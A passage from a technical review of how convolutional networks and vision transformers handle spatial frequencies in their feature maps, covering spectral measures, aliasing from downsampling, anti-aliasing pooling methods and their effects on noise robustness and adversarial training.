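Here $A$ is the magnitude of the DFT coefficient at a given frequency, averaged over a layer's channels and over many images. Frequencies are in radians per sample, so π is the Nyquist limit. A wave at this limit in both directions is a checkerboard. If Δ rises from one layer to the next, the checkerboard has become stronger relative to the average. Researchers still use this measure; for example, *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) applies it to models that process images and text together.

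### Spectra of a ResNet and a vision transformer

Park and Kim used Δ to compare a 50-layer ResNet with a small vision transformer. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and treats them as positions on a grid. In the basic design, the grid stays the same size throughout the network. In each block, self-attention replaces the values at each position with a weighted average over all positions, using weights that depend on the image. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network, then processes each position separately. Both models went through the same 300-epoch training procedure, which randomly altered, blended and partly erased the training images.

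The ResNet amplified high frequencies relative to the average, and the vision transformer tended to reduce them. Within the transformer, self-attention lowered Δ in almost every block and the MLP raised it. The exceptions were the early blocks, where self-attention also raised Δ. Park and Kim found the same general pattern in two other transformers, PiT and Swin. Both shrink their grids in stages as a ResNet does, and Swin also restricts attention to small windows. They conclude that self-attention layers are low-pass filters and convolutions are high-pass filters.

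A rise in Δ across a ResNet does not establish the second half of that conclusion, that its filters are mostly differencing filters. The MLP raises Δ even though it never combines values from different positions and so has no spatial filter. Its increase must come from its nonlinear steps or from the way it recombines channels. A ResNet's convolutional layers are followed by ReLUs, which also create new frequencies and so could contribute to the rise.

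### Variance within a map and noise in the image

Park and Kim also measured the variance of the values in each feature map, which by Parseval's theorem is proportional to the total power at all nonzero frequencies. The variance tended to grow with depth in both networks. Convolutions and MLPs increased it, and self-attention reduced it. In the ResNet it peaked at the end of each stage, just before the next reduction in resolution. PiT and Swin followed the same pattern, except in Swin's third stage, where self-attention held back the increase at the beginning but not at the end.

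The variance result avoids some problems with Δ, but variance weights coarse and fine variation equally. The result shows that the values in a ResNet map vary more towards the end of a stage, but not at which frequencies.

In a third experiment, Park and Kim tested the trained classifiers. They generated random noise, kept only the frequencies within a window 0.1π wide, added the result to the test images and measured the loss of accuracy. They repeated this with the window at different frequencies. The ResNet lost more accuracy to high-frequency noise, and the vision transformer to low-frequency noise. Park and Kim infer that convolutions rely on high-frequency signals, which they associate with texture, and self-attention on low-frequency signals, which they associate with shape.

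The ResNet result is harder to interpret because the high-frequency noise may have had more total power. If each window is a ring around the centre of the spectrum, a ring at 0.9π contains about three times as many coefficients as one at 0.3π, and the published formula does not correct for this. Unequal power cannot explain the contrast between the two networks, however, because the vision transformer is more vulnerable to low-frequency noise. *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reported that high-frequency noise of the same kind impaired a 50-layer ResNet's accuracy. Smoothing the network's maps before each downsampling step made it more robust to such noise.

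Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, found a similar contrast by removing frequencies from images instead of adding noise. Their vision transformer was more accurate than a 50-layer ResNet on ordinary ImageNet photographs (82.0 percent versus 79.8). It was also more accurate on images with only low frequencies, but less accurate on images with only high frequencies. Training also contributed to the contrast. When the same transformer learned from a convolutional network's answers, its accuracy rose to 83.6 percent, mainly because it used high frequencies better.

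The spectra of the feature maps do not directly explain these experiments, which concern frequencies in the image. The finest noise lies far above the Nyquist limit of the ResNet's later maps, so it can appear in them only in another form, such as an envelope or an alias. The high frequencies measured by Δ in those maps are therefore not the frequencies of the noise.

### Other measurements of ResNet maps

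*Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* isolates the high-frequency part of each layer's output in an 18-layer ResNet and computes its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. This norm grew with depth and was higher at the last layer of each stage than at the layer before it.

The number of values in a ResNet's output halves from one stage to the next, so the high-frequency part must have grown per value for its norm to increase. However, the norm measures the absolute size of the high-frequency part, not its share of the total. Each ResNet block adds its output to its input, so low and high frequencies can both grow within a stage, and the norm would then rise even if their proportions stayed the same.

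Evidence from engineers who compress feature maps to save memory points the other way. They use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which is related to the DFT and used in JPEG images, usually on blocks of 8 by 8 values. If neighbouring values are similar, a few low-frequency coefficients hold most of a block's energy and the rest can be stored in few bits. *Band-limited Training and Inference for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which uses the DFT, reports that a quarter to a half of the coefficients usually hold 99 percent of the energy. That energy includes the zero-frequency component, which may account for much of it.

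In *JPEG-ACT*, Evans, Liu and Aamodt compared the entropy of a 50-layer ResNet's convolution outputs before and after the DCT. Entropy is roughly the number of bits needed per value, so a drop after the transform means that neighbouring values are related. The drop was largest in the early layers but persisted even after 40 convolutional layers. The maps still differed from photographs, since the standard JPEG settings gave poor results and the researchers had to tune new ones. They did not see the same drop in the sparse maps that ReLUs produce.

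In *Memory-Efficient CNN Accelerator Based on Interlayer Feature Map Compression* (2021), Shao, Chen and colleagues report the compressed size of the feature maps for each of the first ten groups of layers in several networks. In a 50-layer ResNet, the maps shrank to between 17 and 29 percent of their original size, with no clear trend over depth. In the classifier VGG-16, they shrank to 9 percent in the first group, 73 percent in the fourth and 18 percent in the ninth. These sizes are at best a rough guide to the spectrum, because zeros in a map also make it easier to compress, and because Shao and colleagues discarded more detail in early layers than in deeper ones to protect accuracy.

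In *Drop an Octave*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2019) tested how much resolution feature maps need by training networks in which some channels had half the usual width and height. An ordinary 50-layer ResNet reached 77.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy rose to 78.2 percent with 12.5 percent of the channels at half resolution, and fell to 76.7 percent with 75 percent at half resolution. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the larger receptive field of the half-resolution channels.

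They also took the DFT of 10,000 maps from the third stage of a 101-layer ResNet. The half-resolution channels contained no high frequencies, which is close to guaranteed because a half-resolution grid cannot hold the upper half of the frequency range. The full-resolution channels contained both low and high frequencies. The accuracy results are more informative because they show that a ResNet can learn to classify well with most of its maps confined to lower frequencies. However, these networks learned under that restriction from the start, so an ordinary ResNet may still have finer variation in its maps.

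Some papers assume that deep convolutional maps lose their high frequencies. *From Spatial to Spectral* (2026), on small-object detection, refers to a "spectral collapse" typical of deep convolutional networks. It reports that a new component raised the high-frequency share of energy by more than 0.05 at the final prediction stage. This increase measures the component's effect, but it does not show that the network was losing high frequencies before the component was added.

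A downward trend can also follow from a network's design. *Inception Transformer* (2022) found that high frequencies decreased from layer 6 to layer 18 of its model, but the model is built to give high frequencies a larger role in its lower layers.

### One map, several verdicts

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure frequency content. For example, an 8 by 8 feature map computed from an image 224 pixels wide might be a checkerboard of 4s and 2s. Its average is 3, and every value is 1 above or below that. Its DFT has only two nonzero coefficients, 192 at zero frequency and 64 at the Nyquist limit.

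| Convention | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of power, including the average | 90 percent at zero frequency | Low-frequency |
| Share of power, excluding the average | 100 percent at the Nyquist limit | High-frequency |
| Cycles per image | 4 in each direction, out of a possible 112 | Low-frequency |

With natural logarithms, Δ for this map is log(64/192), or −1.1. If a layer subtracts 2 from every value, the map becomes a checkerboard of 2s and 0s. Both coefficients now equal 64 and Δ rises to 0, even though the pattern is as strong as before. A rise in Δ can therefore mean that fine variation has grown or that the average has fallen. This ambiguity matters for ReLU networks because their maps can have large positive averages.

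Δ also depends on only one high-frequency pattern, the checkerboard. If the 4s and 2s form alternating columns instead, the map still varies as fast as possible from left to right, but its coefficient at (π, π) is zero. Δ then has no finite value, and by this measure the map has no high-frequency content.

Other studies set the boundary between low and high frequencies differently. Kashyap counts frequencies above 60 percent of the Nyquist limit as high. *From Spatial to Spectral* divides its bands at a sixth and a third of the maximum radius of the spectrum. In *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) count everything except the zero-frequency component as high. Under their definition, even a single cycle of brightening and darkening across the whole image counts as high-frequency. Their proof that self-attention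 is a low-pass filter uses this definition, so it concerns the loss of all differences between positions, including coarse ones.

### Comparing grids of different sizes

Downsampling also complicates comparisons across depth. Suppose a 56 by 56 map has amplitudes that fall as 1/f, like those of a natural image, and an ideal filter and downsampling step reduce it to 14 by 14. This step keeps waves up to 7 cycles per image unchanged relative to the average and discards all finer ones, removing about 94 percent of the coefficients without adding new frequencies.

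Δ still rises by log 4, or about 1.4, because it now compares the average with a wave of 7 cycles in each direction instead of 28, and in a 1/f pattern the 7-cycle wave is four times as strong. The map has lost its high frequencies as measured in cycles per image, even though it has gained some in cycles per sample.

This effect raises Δ from stage to stage in a ResNet but not in a basic vision transformer, whose grid stays the same size. It may explain part of the contrast that Park and Kim found, but not the opposite effects of self-attention and MLPs within a block, where the grid size does not change. It is also relevant to the apparent conflict with Tang and colleagues, who found that low frequencies grew stronger with depth in networks that never reduce the size of their feature maps. Comparing layers within one stage avoids this effect.

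The final 7 by 7 grid is hard to measure for a different reason. Its DFT has no coefficient at the Nyquist frequency, π, because each side has an odd number of samples. The highest frequency available is 3 cycles across the map, or 0.86π, so a researcher computing Δ has to use the coefficient at that frequency instead.

The edges also have a large effect because the DFT treats a map as though its right edge continued at its left edge, so a gradual slope across the map looks like a slope followed by a sudden drop. If a row of seven values rises evenly from 0 to 6, about 34 percent of its power (excluding the average) falls at 2 or 3 cycles, the upper two of its three nonzero frequencies. For an even slope across 56 values, only about 3 percent of the power lies in the same range of cycles per sample. The same smooth change across an image therefore has a much larger share of its measured power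 at high frequencies on the coarser grid.

Averaging a spectrum over rings of equal frequency also becomes unreliable on small maps. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) describes this problem for 3 by 3 filters, where ordinary rings can be empty or contain very few coefficients, and instead groups coefficients by their exact distance from the centre. A 7 by 7 map has only ten such distances, so even this grouping gives a profile with few points.

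### Sparse maps and the place of measurement

If some cells of a 7 by 7 map equal 1 and the rest equal 0, the share of power at zero frequency equals the share of active cells. It is 51 percent with 25 active cells and 10 percent with 5. If the active cells lie at random positions, the remaining power spreads evenly over the other frequencies on average. The extreme case is a map with a single active cell, which has a flat spectrum.

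The high frequencies in such a map indicate only that the channel responds in a small area, and the channel could still be insensitive to all fine texture in the image. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transform-Based Feature Map Compression for CNN Inference*, found that later maps in a 50-layer ResNet were very sparse when measured after the last ReLU of each block. The DCT compressed the early maps well, but for the later ones they relied on the zeros for compression and stored the remaining values with fewer bits.

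Measuring the same layer before and after the ReLU can give different results, both of them correct. When Evans and colleagues examined layers deep in the network, they found related neighbouring values in the dense convolution outputs but not in the sparse ReLU outputs.

Whether a measurement comes before or after downsampling matters just as much. Sampling the checkerboard of 4s and 2s with a stride of 2 leaves a 4 by 4 grid of all 4s, or all 2s if the sampling starts one cell to the side. Average pooling over 2 by 2 blocks gives 3 everywhere. Either operation turns a map whose variation is all at the Nyquist limit into a constant one. A stage's last map and the next stage's first map can therefore have opposite spectra, and the variance peaks in the ResNet occur exactly at this boundary.

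## Downsampling and aliasing

Subsampling keeps every second value of a map in each direction, which discards three quarters of the values. Frequencies too high for the smaller grid reappear there as coarser patterns unless an earlier step has removed them, and any noise among them becomes coarse too. The argument's second premise, that downsampling discards whatever fine detail the convolutions have left in a map, therefore does not hold for subsampling alone.

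### The sampling theorem

The sampling theorem states that a grid of samples determines a signal exactly if the signal contains only frequencies below the grid's Nyquist limit. With a stride of 2 there is one sample for every two pixels, so the limit drops from 1/2 to 1/4 cycle per pixel. A wave at a frequency f between 1/4 and 1/2 then gives the same samples as a wave at 1/2 − f. For example, a wave at 3/8 becomes indistinguishable from one at 1/8:

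| Pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wave at 1/8 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Wave at 3/8 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

The two rows differ only at the odd pixels, which a stride of 2 skips, so both waves become 1, 0, −1, 0. The finest possible pattern, at 1/2 cycle per pixel, becomes constant, as the checkerboard of 4s and 2s did.

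A low-pass filter applied after downsampling cannot undo this aliasing. The 3/8 wave now has the same frequency as a genuine 1/8 wave, so a filter that removes one also removes the other.

In two dimensions, Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, give a general formula for how subsampling mixes frequencies. For a map with $M$ rows and $N$ columns and a stride of 2, it amounts to

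$$G'_{uv} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(G_{u,\,v} + G_{u+M/2,\,v} + G_{u,\,v+N/2} + G_{u+M/2,\,v+N/2}\right),$$

where $G$ stands for the DFT coefficients of the original map and $G'$ for those of the smaller one. Every coefficient of the smaller map is therefore the mean of four coefficients of the larger one, and only one of the four belongs at that frequency.

Keeping every second pixel in each direction of a white-noise image leaves the noise power per value unchanged, because the remaining values are still independent and just as large on average. A quarter of that power comes from frequencies the smaller grid can represent, and the other three quarters is aliased from higher frequencies. After five rounds of plain subsampling, a 7 by 7 grid would still have all of the original noise power per value, whereas the ideal filter considered earlier would leave 1/1,024 of it.

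### Filters, pooling and strides

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur the map before subsampling it. The next table shows how much of each wave remains after common blurs, with each filter applied along the wave. The last two columns are for white noise filtered in both directions and then subsampled by 2.

| Filter before subsampling | Wave at 1/8 | Wave at 3/8 | Noise power left | Aliased part of the original noise power |
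| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| [1, 1]/2 | 92% | 38% | 25% | 8% |
| [1, 2, 1]/4 | 85% | 15% | 14% | 2% |
| [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]/16 | 73% | 2% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Ideal low-pass | 100% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The shortest blur leaves as much noise as the ideal filter, but a third of the noise it leaves is aliased. The longest blur leaves much less noise because it also weakens frequencies that the smaller grid can represent. A network with blurs may therefore resist noise better because it has less aliasing or because it smooths more.

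Average pooling over 2 by 2 blocks applies the filter [1, 1]/2 in both directions and then subsamples. A strided convolution also filters and then subsamples, but its filter is learned, so its aliasing depends on the weights. Weights of [1, 2, 1]/4 suppress most of a wave at 3/8 cycles per sample, whereas [−1, 2, −1]/4 passes 85 percent of that wave and only 15 percent of one at 1/8 cycles per sample.

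Max-pooling takes the maximum at every position and then subsamples the result, as Zhang (2019) points out in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. In Zhang's example, pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the row by one pixel first gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Applying a [1, 2, 1]/4 blur between the two steps changes these outputs to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are closer to each other.

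Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* that average pooling leaves the expected value unchanged and reduces the noise variance in proportion to the window's area, whereas max-pooling shifts the result upwards. For example, on a flat patch with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the average of four values has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the maximum has a standard deviation of 0.7 and is 1.03 too high on average.

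Kim and colleagues trained 50-layer ResNets on five small image collections and tested them on images with Gaussian noise. Replacing the network's one max-pooling step with average pooling improved accuracy on all five collections. Accuracy rose from 27.3 to 43.1 percent on aircraft but only from 26.1 to 26.8 percent on birds. Keeping one value from each block without taking a maximum or average gave lower accuracy than max-pooling on three of the five.

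They also found that ResNet variants that average before a convolution when downsampling were more accurate under noise, on every collection, than variants that use a strided 1 by 1 convolution. However, the two strided variants differed in accuracy by up to 20 points, so other design features must matter too.

### Aliasing in trained classifiers

To find out whether a network learns to blur its maps before every subsampling step, Ribeiro and Schön examined a 34-layer ResNet with 73.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet. They split each downsampling step into a dense operation and a subsampling, and took the DFT before and after the subsampling. For each new coefficient, they checked which of the four original coefficients contributed more than a tenth of the largest magnitude in the subsampled map's spectrum.

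Roughly half of the frequency components were aliased, and most of these combined several original frequencies. Aliasing was more common in the final layers, while more of the components in the early layers were too weak to count. This fits the measurements in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021), which show more high-frequency energy in deeper maps. The paper's proposed method learns stronger blurs for deeper layers.

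Some parts of a ResNet cannot prevent aliasing themselves, and only the layers before them could. At the start of a stage, the skip connection, which carries the block's input past its main convolutions, must shrink the feature map to match the block's output. It does so with a 1 by 1 convolution at stride 2, which reads one position in four and ignores the rest. Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues (2020), in *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks*, note that a 1 by 1 filter cannot blur, so this step produces aliases whenever its input contains frequencies above the new limit.

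Yet aliasing in individual maps does not necessarily stop a network from telling frequencies apart. Ribeiro and Schön trained small ResNets to recognise 400 combinations of horizontal and vertical frequency in noisy 32 by 32 patterns. One network reached 99.2 percent accuracy even though more than half of its intermediate frequency components were aliased. Adding channels could improve accuracy on the noisier version of the task, but adding layers did not. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that the channels hold redundant information from which later layers can recover the original frequencies.

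For example, suppose we apply the two filters above to a map containing a wave of height L at frequency 1/8 and one of height H at 3/8, aligned as in the first table. After subsampling, the averaging channel contains a wave of height 0.85L + 0.15H, and the differencing channel contains one of height 0.15L + 0.85H. A later layer that receives both channels can recover L and H. Downsampling can therefore preserve fine noise as well as usable fine detail.

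The share of aliased components was almost the same for images the ImageNet classifier got right and images it got wrong. The share rose only slightly under adversarial attack, and Ribeiro and Schön doubt that aliasing is the main weakness such attacks exploit. However, their measure counts aliased frequencies without considering how much each one affects the prediction, so it could miss a few harmful aliases.

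### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's method, BlurPool, inserts a fixed blur directly before the subsampling:

1. Compute the maximum, or the convolution and its ReLU, at every position.
2. Blur each resulting map with a small fixed filter, such as [1, 2, 1]/4 in both directions.
3. Keep every second value in each direction.

Average pooling already blurs its input, and the method replaces that blur with a stronger one. In a 50-layer ResNet, the method leaves the first strided convolution unchanged because evaluating it at every position would require a lot of computation.

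The method was meant mainly to keep predictions stable when an image shifts by a few pixels. This ResNet predicted the same class for two shifted copies of an image 0.8 percentage points more often with the shortest blur in the table, 1.7 points with the middle one and 2.1 points with the longest. ImageNet accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which was unexpected because earlier attempts to add blurs had reduced it.

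Stability under shifts depends only partly on aliasing. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a subsampling method that achieves perfect shift invariance without blurring, though adding blur still improves accuracy. Conversely, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that networks with blurring remained sensitive to shifts on images unlike their training data, where a one-pixel shift could have up to a 20 percent chance of changing the top prediction.

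Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a blur at different locations in a 50-layer ResNet, which reached 76.49 percent accuracy on ImageNet without blurring. Blurring at the strided skip connections raised accuracy to as much as 77.15 percent, the largest gain from any single location. The best result was 76.88 percent for blurring at the strided convolutions inside the blocks and 76.56 percent for blurring at the max-pooling step. Blurring around the first convolution lowered accuracy, probably because its 7 by 7 filters are already large enough to learn a blur.

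ImageNet-C tests robustness to 15 kinds of image corruption, including noise, at five levels of severity. The score for each kind is the network's error as a percentage of AlexNet's error, so lower is better. Adding blurs at all three useful locations reduced the average score from 71.4 to 70.0 and the error on clean images from 23.5 to 22.5 percent. The scores for the three kinds of pixel noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse) each improved by one point.

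Differences in training outweighed these gains. Vasconcelos and colleagues list average scores of 76.7 for a published ResNet of the same depth and 73.4 for a BlurPool version. Their own ResNet without any added blur did better than both. Its Gaussian noise score was 69, compared with 80 for the published ResNet and 73 for BlurPool. Comparing networks trained differently can therefore suggest a large benefit from anti-aliasing when most of the difference has other causes.

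The benefit persisted when training included RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images. Adding blurs at the skip connections and the max-pooling step lowered the average score from 67.4 to 65.2 and the Gaussian noise score from 60 to 58.

### Wavelet pooling

A discrete wavelet transform splits a feature map into four maps of half the width and height. One contains the low frequencies, and the other three contain horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. *WaveCNet* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces each downsampling step with this transform and passes on only the low-frequency map. The transform replaces max-pooling directly, and a strided convolution becomes a convolution with stride 1 followed by the transform.

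With the simplest wavelet, Haar, the low-frequency map is the 2 by 2 average multiplied by 2. Other wavelets use longer filters. In a 50-layer ResNet, Haar raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.15 to 76.89 percent and improved the average ImageNet-C score for the three kinds of noise, where lower is better, from 81.3 to 78.5. The best wavelet for noise lowered that score to 72.1. An 18-layer ResNet gained more in accuracy (69.76 to 71.47 percent with Haar), and its noise score improved from 89.0 to 80.9.

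The results for VGG16, which downsamples only by max-pooling, were much weaker. Its noise score was 87.6 without wavelets, 87.4 with Haar, and between 85.6 and 93.7 with the other wavelets. This is hard to explain if aliasing is the main reason noise harms a classifier, since the wavelets replaced every downsampling step.

Li and colleagues also tested adversarial images computed against a different network, InceptionV3. Under PGD, the strongest of these attacks for which they highlight results, the accuracy of a 101-layer ResNet rose from 53.9 to as much as 58.3 percent. This is a mild test because the attacker had no access to the ResNet.

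### Cutting frequencies in the Fourier domain

Short blurs always leave some aliasing. FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling, which Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, introduced, removes it completely:

1. Take the DFT of each map and move the low frequencies to the centre.
2. Keep the central half in each direction, which contains the frequencies the smaller grid can hold.
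3. Apply the inverse DFT to obtain a map of half the width and height.

With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, this made little difference to an 18-layer ResNet. Accuracy fell from 95.08 to 94.66 percent on clean images and rose from 74.38 to 74.70 percent on corrupted ones. Under a weak PGD attack that could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, accuracy rose from 7.2 to 10.0 percent. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that removing aliases is not enough to make a network robust. An exact cut also cannot remove noise that a ReLU has already turned into a higher average.

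The cut has a side effect. A filter with a sharp edge in the frequency domain corresponds to an endlessly rippling filter in the image, so faint copies of an edge appear beside it. Engineers call this ringing, and they attribute it to spectral leakage. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, found such ripples around a zebra's head after repeated FLC pooling. Their method, ASAP (aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling), multiplies the spectrum by a Hamming window before the cut. In each direction, the window is

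$$H(n) = \alpha - (1-\alpha)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi n}{N}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{25}{46}.$$

With zero frequency at the centre of the spectrum, the window equals 1 there, 0.54 at the cut and 0.09 at the original Nyquist limit. It therefore reduces the drop at the cut but does not remove it. The window also weakens frequencies that FLC would keep, so about 13 percent of white noise power remains after ASAP, compared with 25 percent after FLC.

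Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper trained several networks on CIFAR-10 under identical settings, with five random seeds each. The table gives mean accuracy on corrupted images.

| Network | Original downsampling | FLC | ASAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 76.9% | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 77.1% | 79.3% | 79.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.6% |

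Most of the improvement came from FLC, and the leakage fix added at most 0.6 points. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Under APGD, an adaptive version of PGD, ASAP raised accuracy from 72.5 to 75.1 percent in ResNet-18 but lowered it from 68.8 to 68.0 percent in PreAct-ResNet-18, a variant that applies normalisation and ReLU before each convolution. The FLC paper had reported a gain of only 0.3 points on corrupted images for PreAct-ResNet-18, compared with 2.7 here, so the benefit depends on the training settings.

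On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 40.8 percent to 50.5 percent with FLC and 50.8 percent with ASAP. These gains are less reliable than the CIFAR-10 results because the original network used pretrained weights from PyTorch, while the other two were newly trained. Against an APGD attack of 1/255, all three had less than 1 percent accuracy.

### Catastrophic overfitting

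Anti-aliasing had its largest effect in adversarial training, which trains a network to classify images that an attack has altered. The attack that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It finds the direction in which changing each pixel would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel by the full allowed amount ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the directions after each one, which makes it stronger but several times slower.

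Training on FGSM images sometimes fails suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network remains accurate on FGSM images but its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero. Grabinski and colleagues had earlier found less aliasing in adversarially robust networks than in ordinary ones, and they observed that aliasing increased when catastrophic overfitting occurred. They then used FGSM with ε = 8/255 to train PreAct-ResNet-18 networks with different kinds of downsampling on CIFAR-10.

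| Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90.8% | 90.4% | 0.2% |
| Original, training stopped early | 82.9% | 61.7% | 11.8% |
| BlurPool | 86.2% | 78.4% | 1.3% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.0% | 64.2% | 12.1% |
| FLC | 84.8% | 58.3% | 38.4% |

Only FLC kept substantial accuracy under PGD. In a wider network, early stopping also worked fairly well (31.3 percent, compared with 39.5 for FLC), but the other methods did not. An epoch took 34.5 seconds with FLC and 115.4 seconds when training on PGD images.

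*Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some connection between aliasing and the sudden failure. For strided layers with one-dimensional filters, it relates aliasing to numerical stability, which depends on how much a layer can stretch or shrink its input. Poor stability can leave a network vulnerable to attack. This relation does not establish that aliasing causes the failure.

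Two experiments suggest that the connection is weaker than the table implies. The ASAP paper repeated FGSM training with three seeds per network. PreAct-ResNet-18 with its original downsampling did not fail, and its accuracy under PGD was 32.5 percent, close to the 33.2 percent it reached with either FLC or ASAP. In WideResNet-50-2, FLC averaged 29.7 percent with a standard deviation of 11.8, so at least one run probably did much worse than the others. ASAP was stable at 37.6 percent.

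In the other experiment, reported in an appendix to the FLC paper, Grabinski and colleagues added a second path that high-pass filters the map, subsamples it with a stride of 2 and adds the result to the FLC output. Any frequencies in this path above the new Nyquist limit are aliased. Accuracy under PGD was still 38.0 percent, compared with 38.4 for FLC alone. If the two paths have equal weight and split the spectrum at the same point, their sum is ordinary subsampling, which had failed in the main experiment. Removing aliases may make catastrophic overfitting less likely, but these results show that networks can avoid it with aliases present.

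### Alias removal or smoothing

All the remedies weaken high frequencies, but there is good evidence that their gains in clean accuracy do not come from smoothing in general. When Vasconcelos and colleagues blurred around every convolution, including those that do not downsample, accuracy fell from 76.5 percent to between 61.5 and 74.2 percent. They also tested whether the blur helps by giving the next filter a wider view of the image. An arrangement that gave an even wider view lowered accuracy at the first convolution and the max-pooling step, but at the strided convolutions inside the blocks, accuracy remained slightly above the original network's.

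A third experiment reduced aliasing without blurring, by removing the stride from the first strided convolution in an 18-layer ResNet. This raised average accuracy on eight datasets of small images from 75.3 to 77.9 percent, while blurring before that layer raised it to 77.0 percent. Removing the stride also increases resolution, which may itself have improved accuracy, so the result does not completely isolate the effect of aliasing.

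*Frequency Pooling* (Zhang, 2021; not the Zhang who invented BlurPool) used the same kind of exact cut as FLC and varied its position. An 18-layer ResNet reached 73.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the cut kept every frequency the smaller grid could hold, 73.5 percent when it kept three quarters of that range in each direction, and 62.6 percent when it kept half. Removing more frequencies than necessary to prevent aliasing therefore reduced accuracy. But BlurPool, which leaves some aliasing, reached 74.5 percent in the same setting, so removing the remaining aliasing brought no benefit either.

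The evidence on noise is weaker, and some of it favours smoothing or other changes in the network as the cause. Li and colleagues tested a version of their 18-layer ResNet that averages all four wavelet maps instead of keeping only the low-frequency one. With the Haar wavelet, this average is one of the four original values, halved, so the network subsamples without removing any aliases. Its noise score was 83.2, compared with 89.0 for the original network and 80.9 for the version that keeps only low frequencies. More than two thirds of the apparent gain therefore came without alias removal. That part may be due to dropping max-pooling or to differences in training, since the original network again used PyTorch's pretrained weights.

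The remaining 2.3 points come from replacing subsampling with a 2 by 2 average, but an average both smooths and reduces aliasing, so the result does not separate the two effects. The recent comparison by Kim and colleagues has the same limitation. Their theory predicts that noise power falls with the square of the downsampling factor if a suitable low-pass filter comes first, but it does not distinguish between removing noise at frequencies the smaller grid can represent and preventing higher-frequency noise from aliasing into that range.

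A sharper test would compare 2 by 2 averaging with an exact low-pass cutoff in identically trained networks. Both leave 25 percent of white noise power, but only averaging aliases any of it, about a third. If aliased noise is especially harmful, the network with the exact cutoff should classify noisy images more accurately.

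## Which image frequencies each layer responds to

One can directly test which image frequencies affect a layer by adding a wave of one frequency to the image and measuring how much the layer's output changes. The spectrum of the layer's maps does not identify these frequencies, because a fine wave in the image can reach a deep layer as an envelope or an alias.

### Fourier heat maps

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, present the results of this test as a chart called a Fourier heat map. They start from patterns $U_{ij}$, each a pure wave scaled so that its squared values sum to 1. They multiply the pattern by a strength $v$ and a random sign $r$ and add it to each colour channel of an image. If $z_h(X)$ is the output of layer $h$ for image $X$, the layer's heat map over $n$ images is

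$$Z_h[i,j] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\left\| z_h\big(X^{(\ell)}\big) - z_h\big(X^{(\ell)} + r\,v\,U_{ij}\big)\right\|.$$

The heat map has one entry for every frequency in the image, with the lowest in the centre, regardless of the resolution of the layer's feature maps. The last layer of a 50-layer ResNet has 7 by 7 feature maps, but its heat map still has 224 by 224 entries. If a channel turns 56-cycle stripes into a flat feature map, its heat map has a bright spot at 56 cycles.

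Yin and colleagues include a figure with heat maps for five points in a WideResNet (a ResNet variant with more channels) trained on CIFAR-10. The points are the first convolution, the three groups of residual blocks and the class scores. They do not discuss individual layers.

The paper's heat maps of test error show how often the whole network is wrong when the image contains each wave. On CIFAR-10, the waves changed a typical pixel by an eighth of the brightness range, and a network with ordinary training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. So was a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, tested at frequencies up to 31 cycles per image in each direction. Some of these waves reduced its accuracy to below 30 percent.

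The ResNet in the ImageNet test computes its class scores only from the averages of its last feature maps, which are 7 by 7, so a wave that changes the prediction must have changed those averages. Most of the waves tested are too fine for a 7 by 7 grid to represent, but they still affect the last maps.

Brightness is not comparable between different layers' heat maps. Suppose one layer multiplies all its outputs by ten and the next divides them by ten. The network's predictions stay the same, but the first layer's heat map becomes ten times brighter. Duplicating every channel in a layer also makes its map brighter, by a factor of √2. A fair comparison requires dividing each layer's map by how much that layer's outputs differ between images, as the noise sensitivity calculation does. Without that step, only the pattern within each map is meaningful, such as the ratio between the responses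 to fine and coarse waves.

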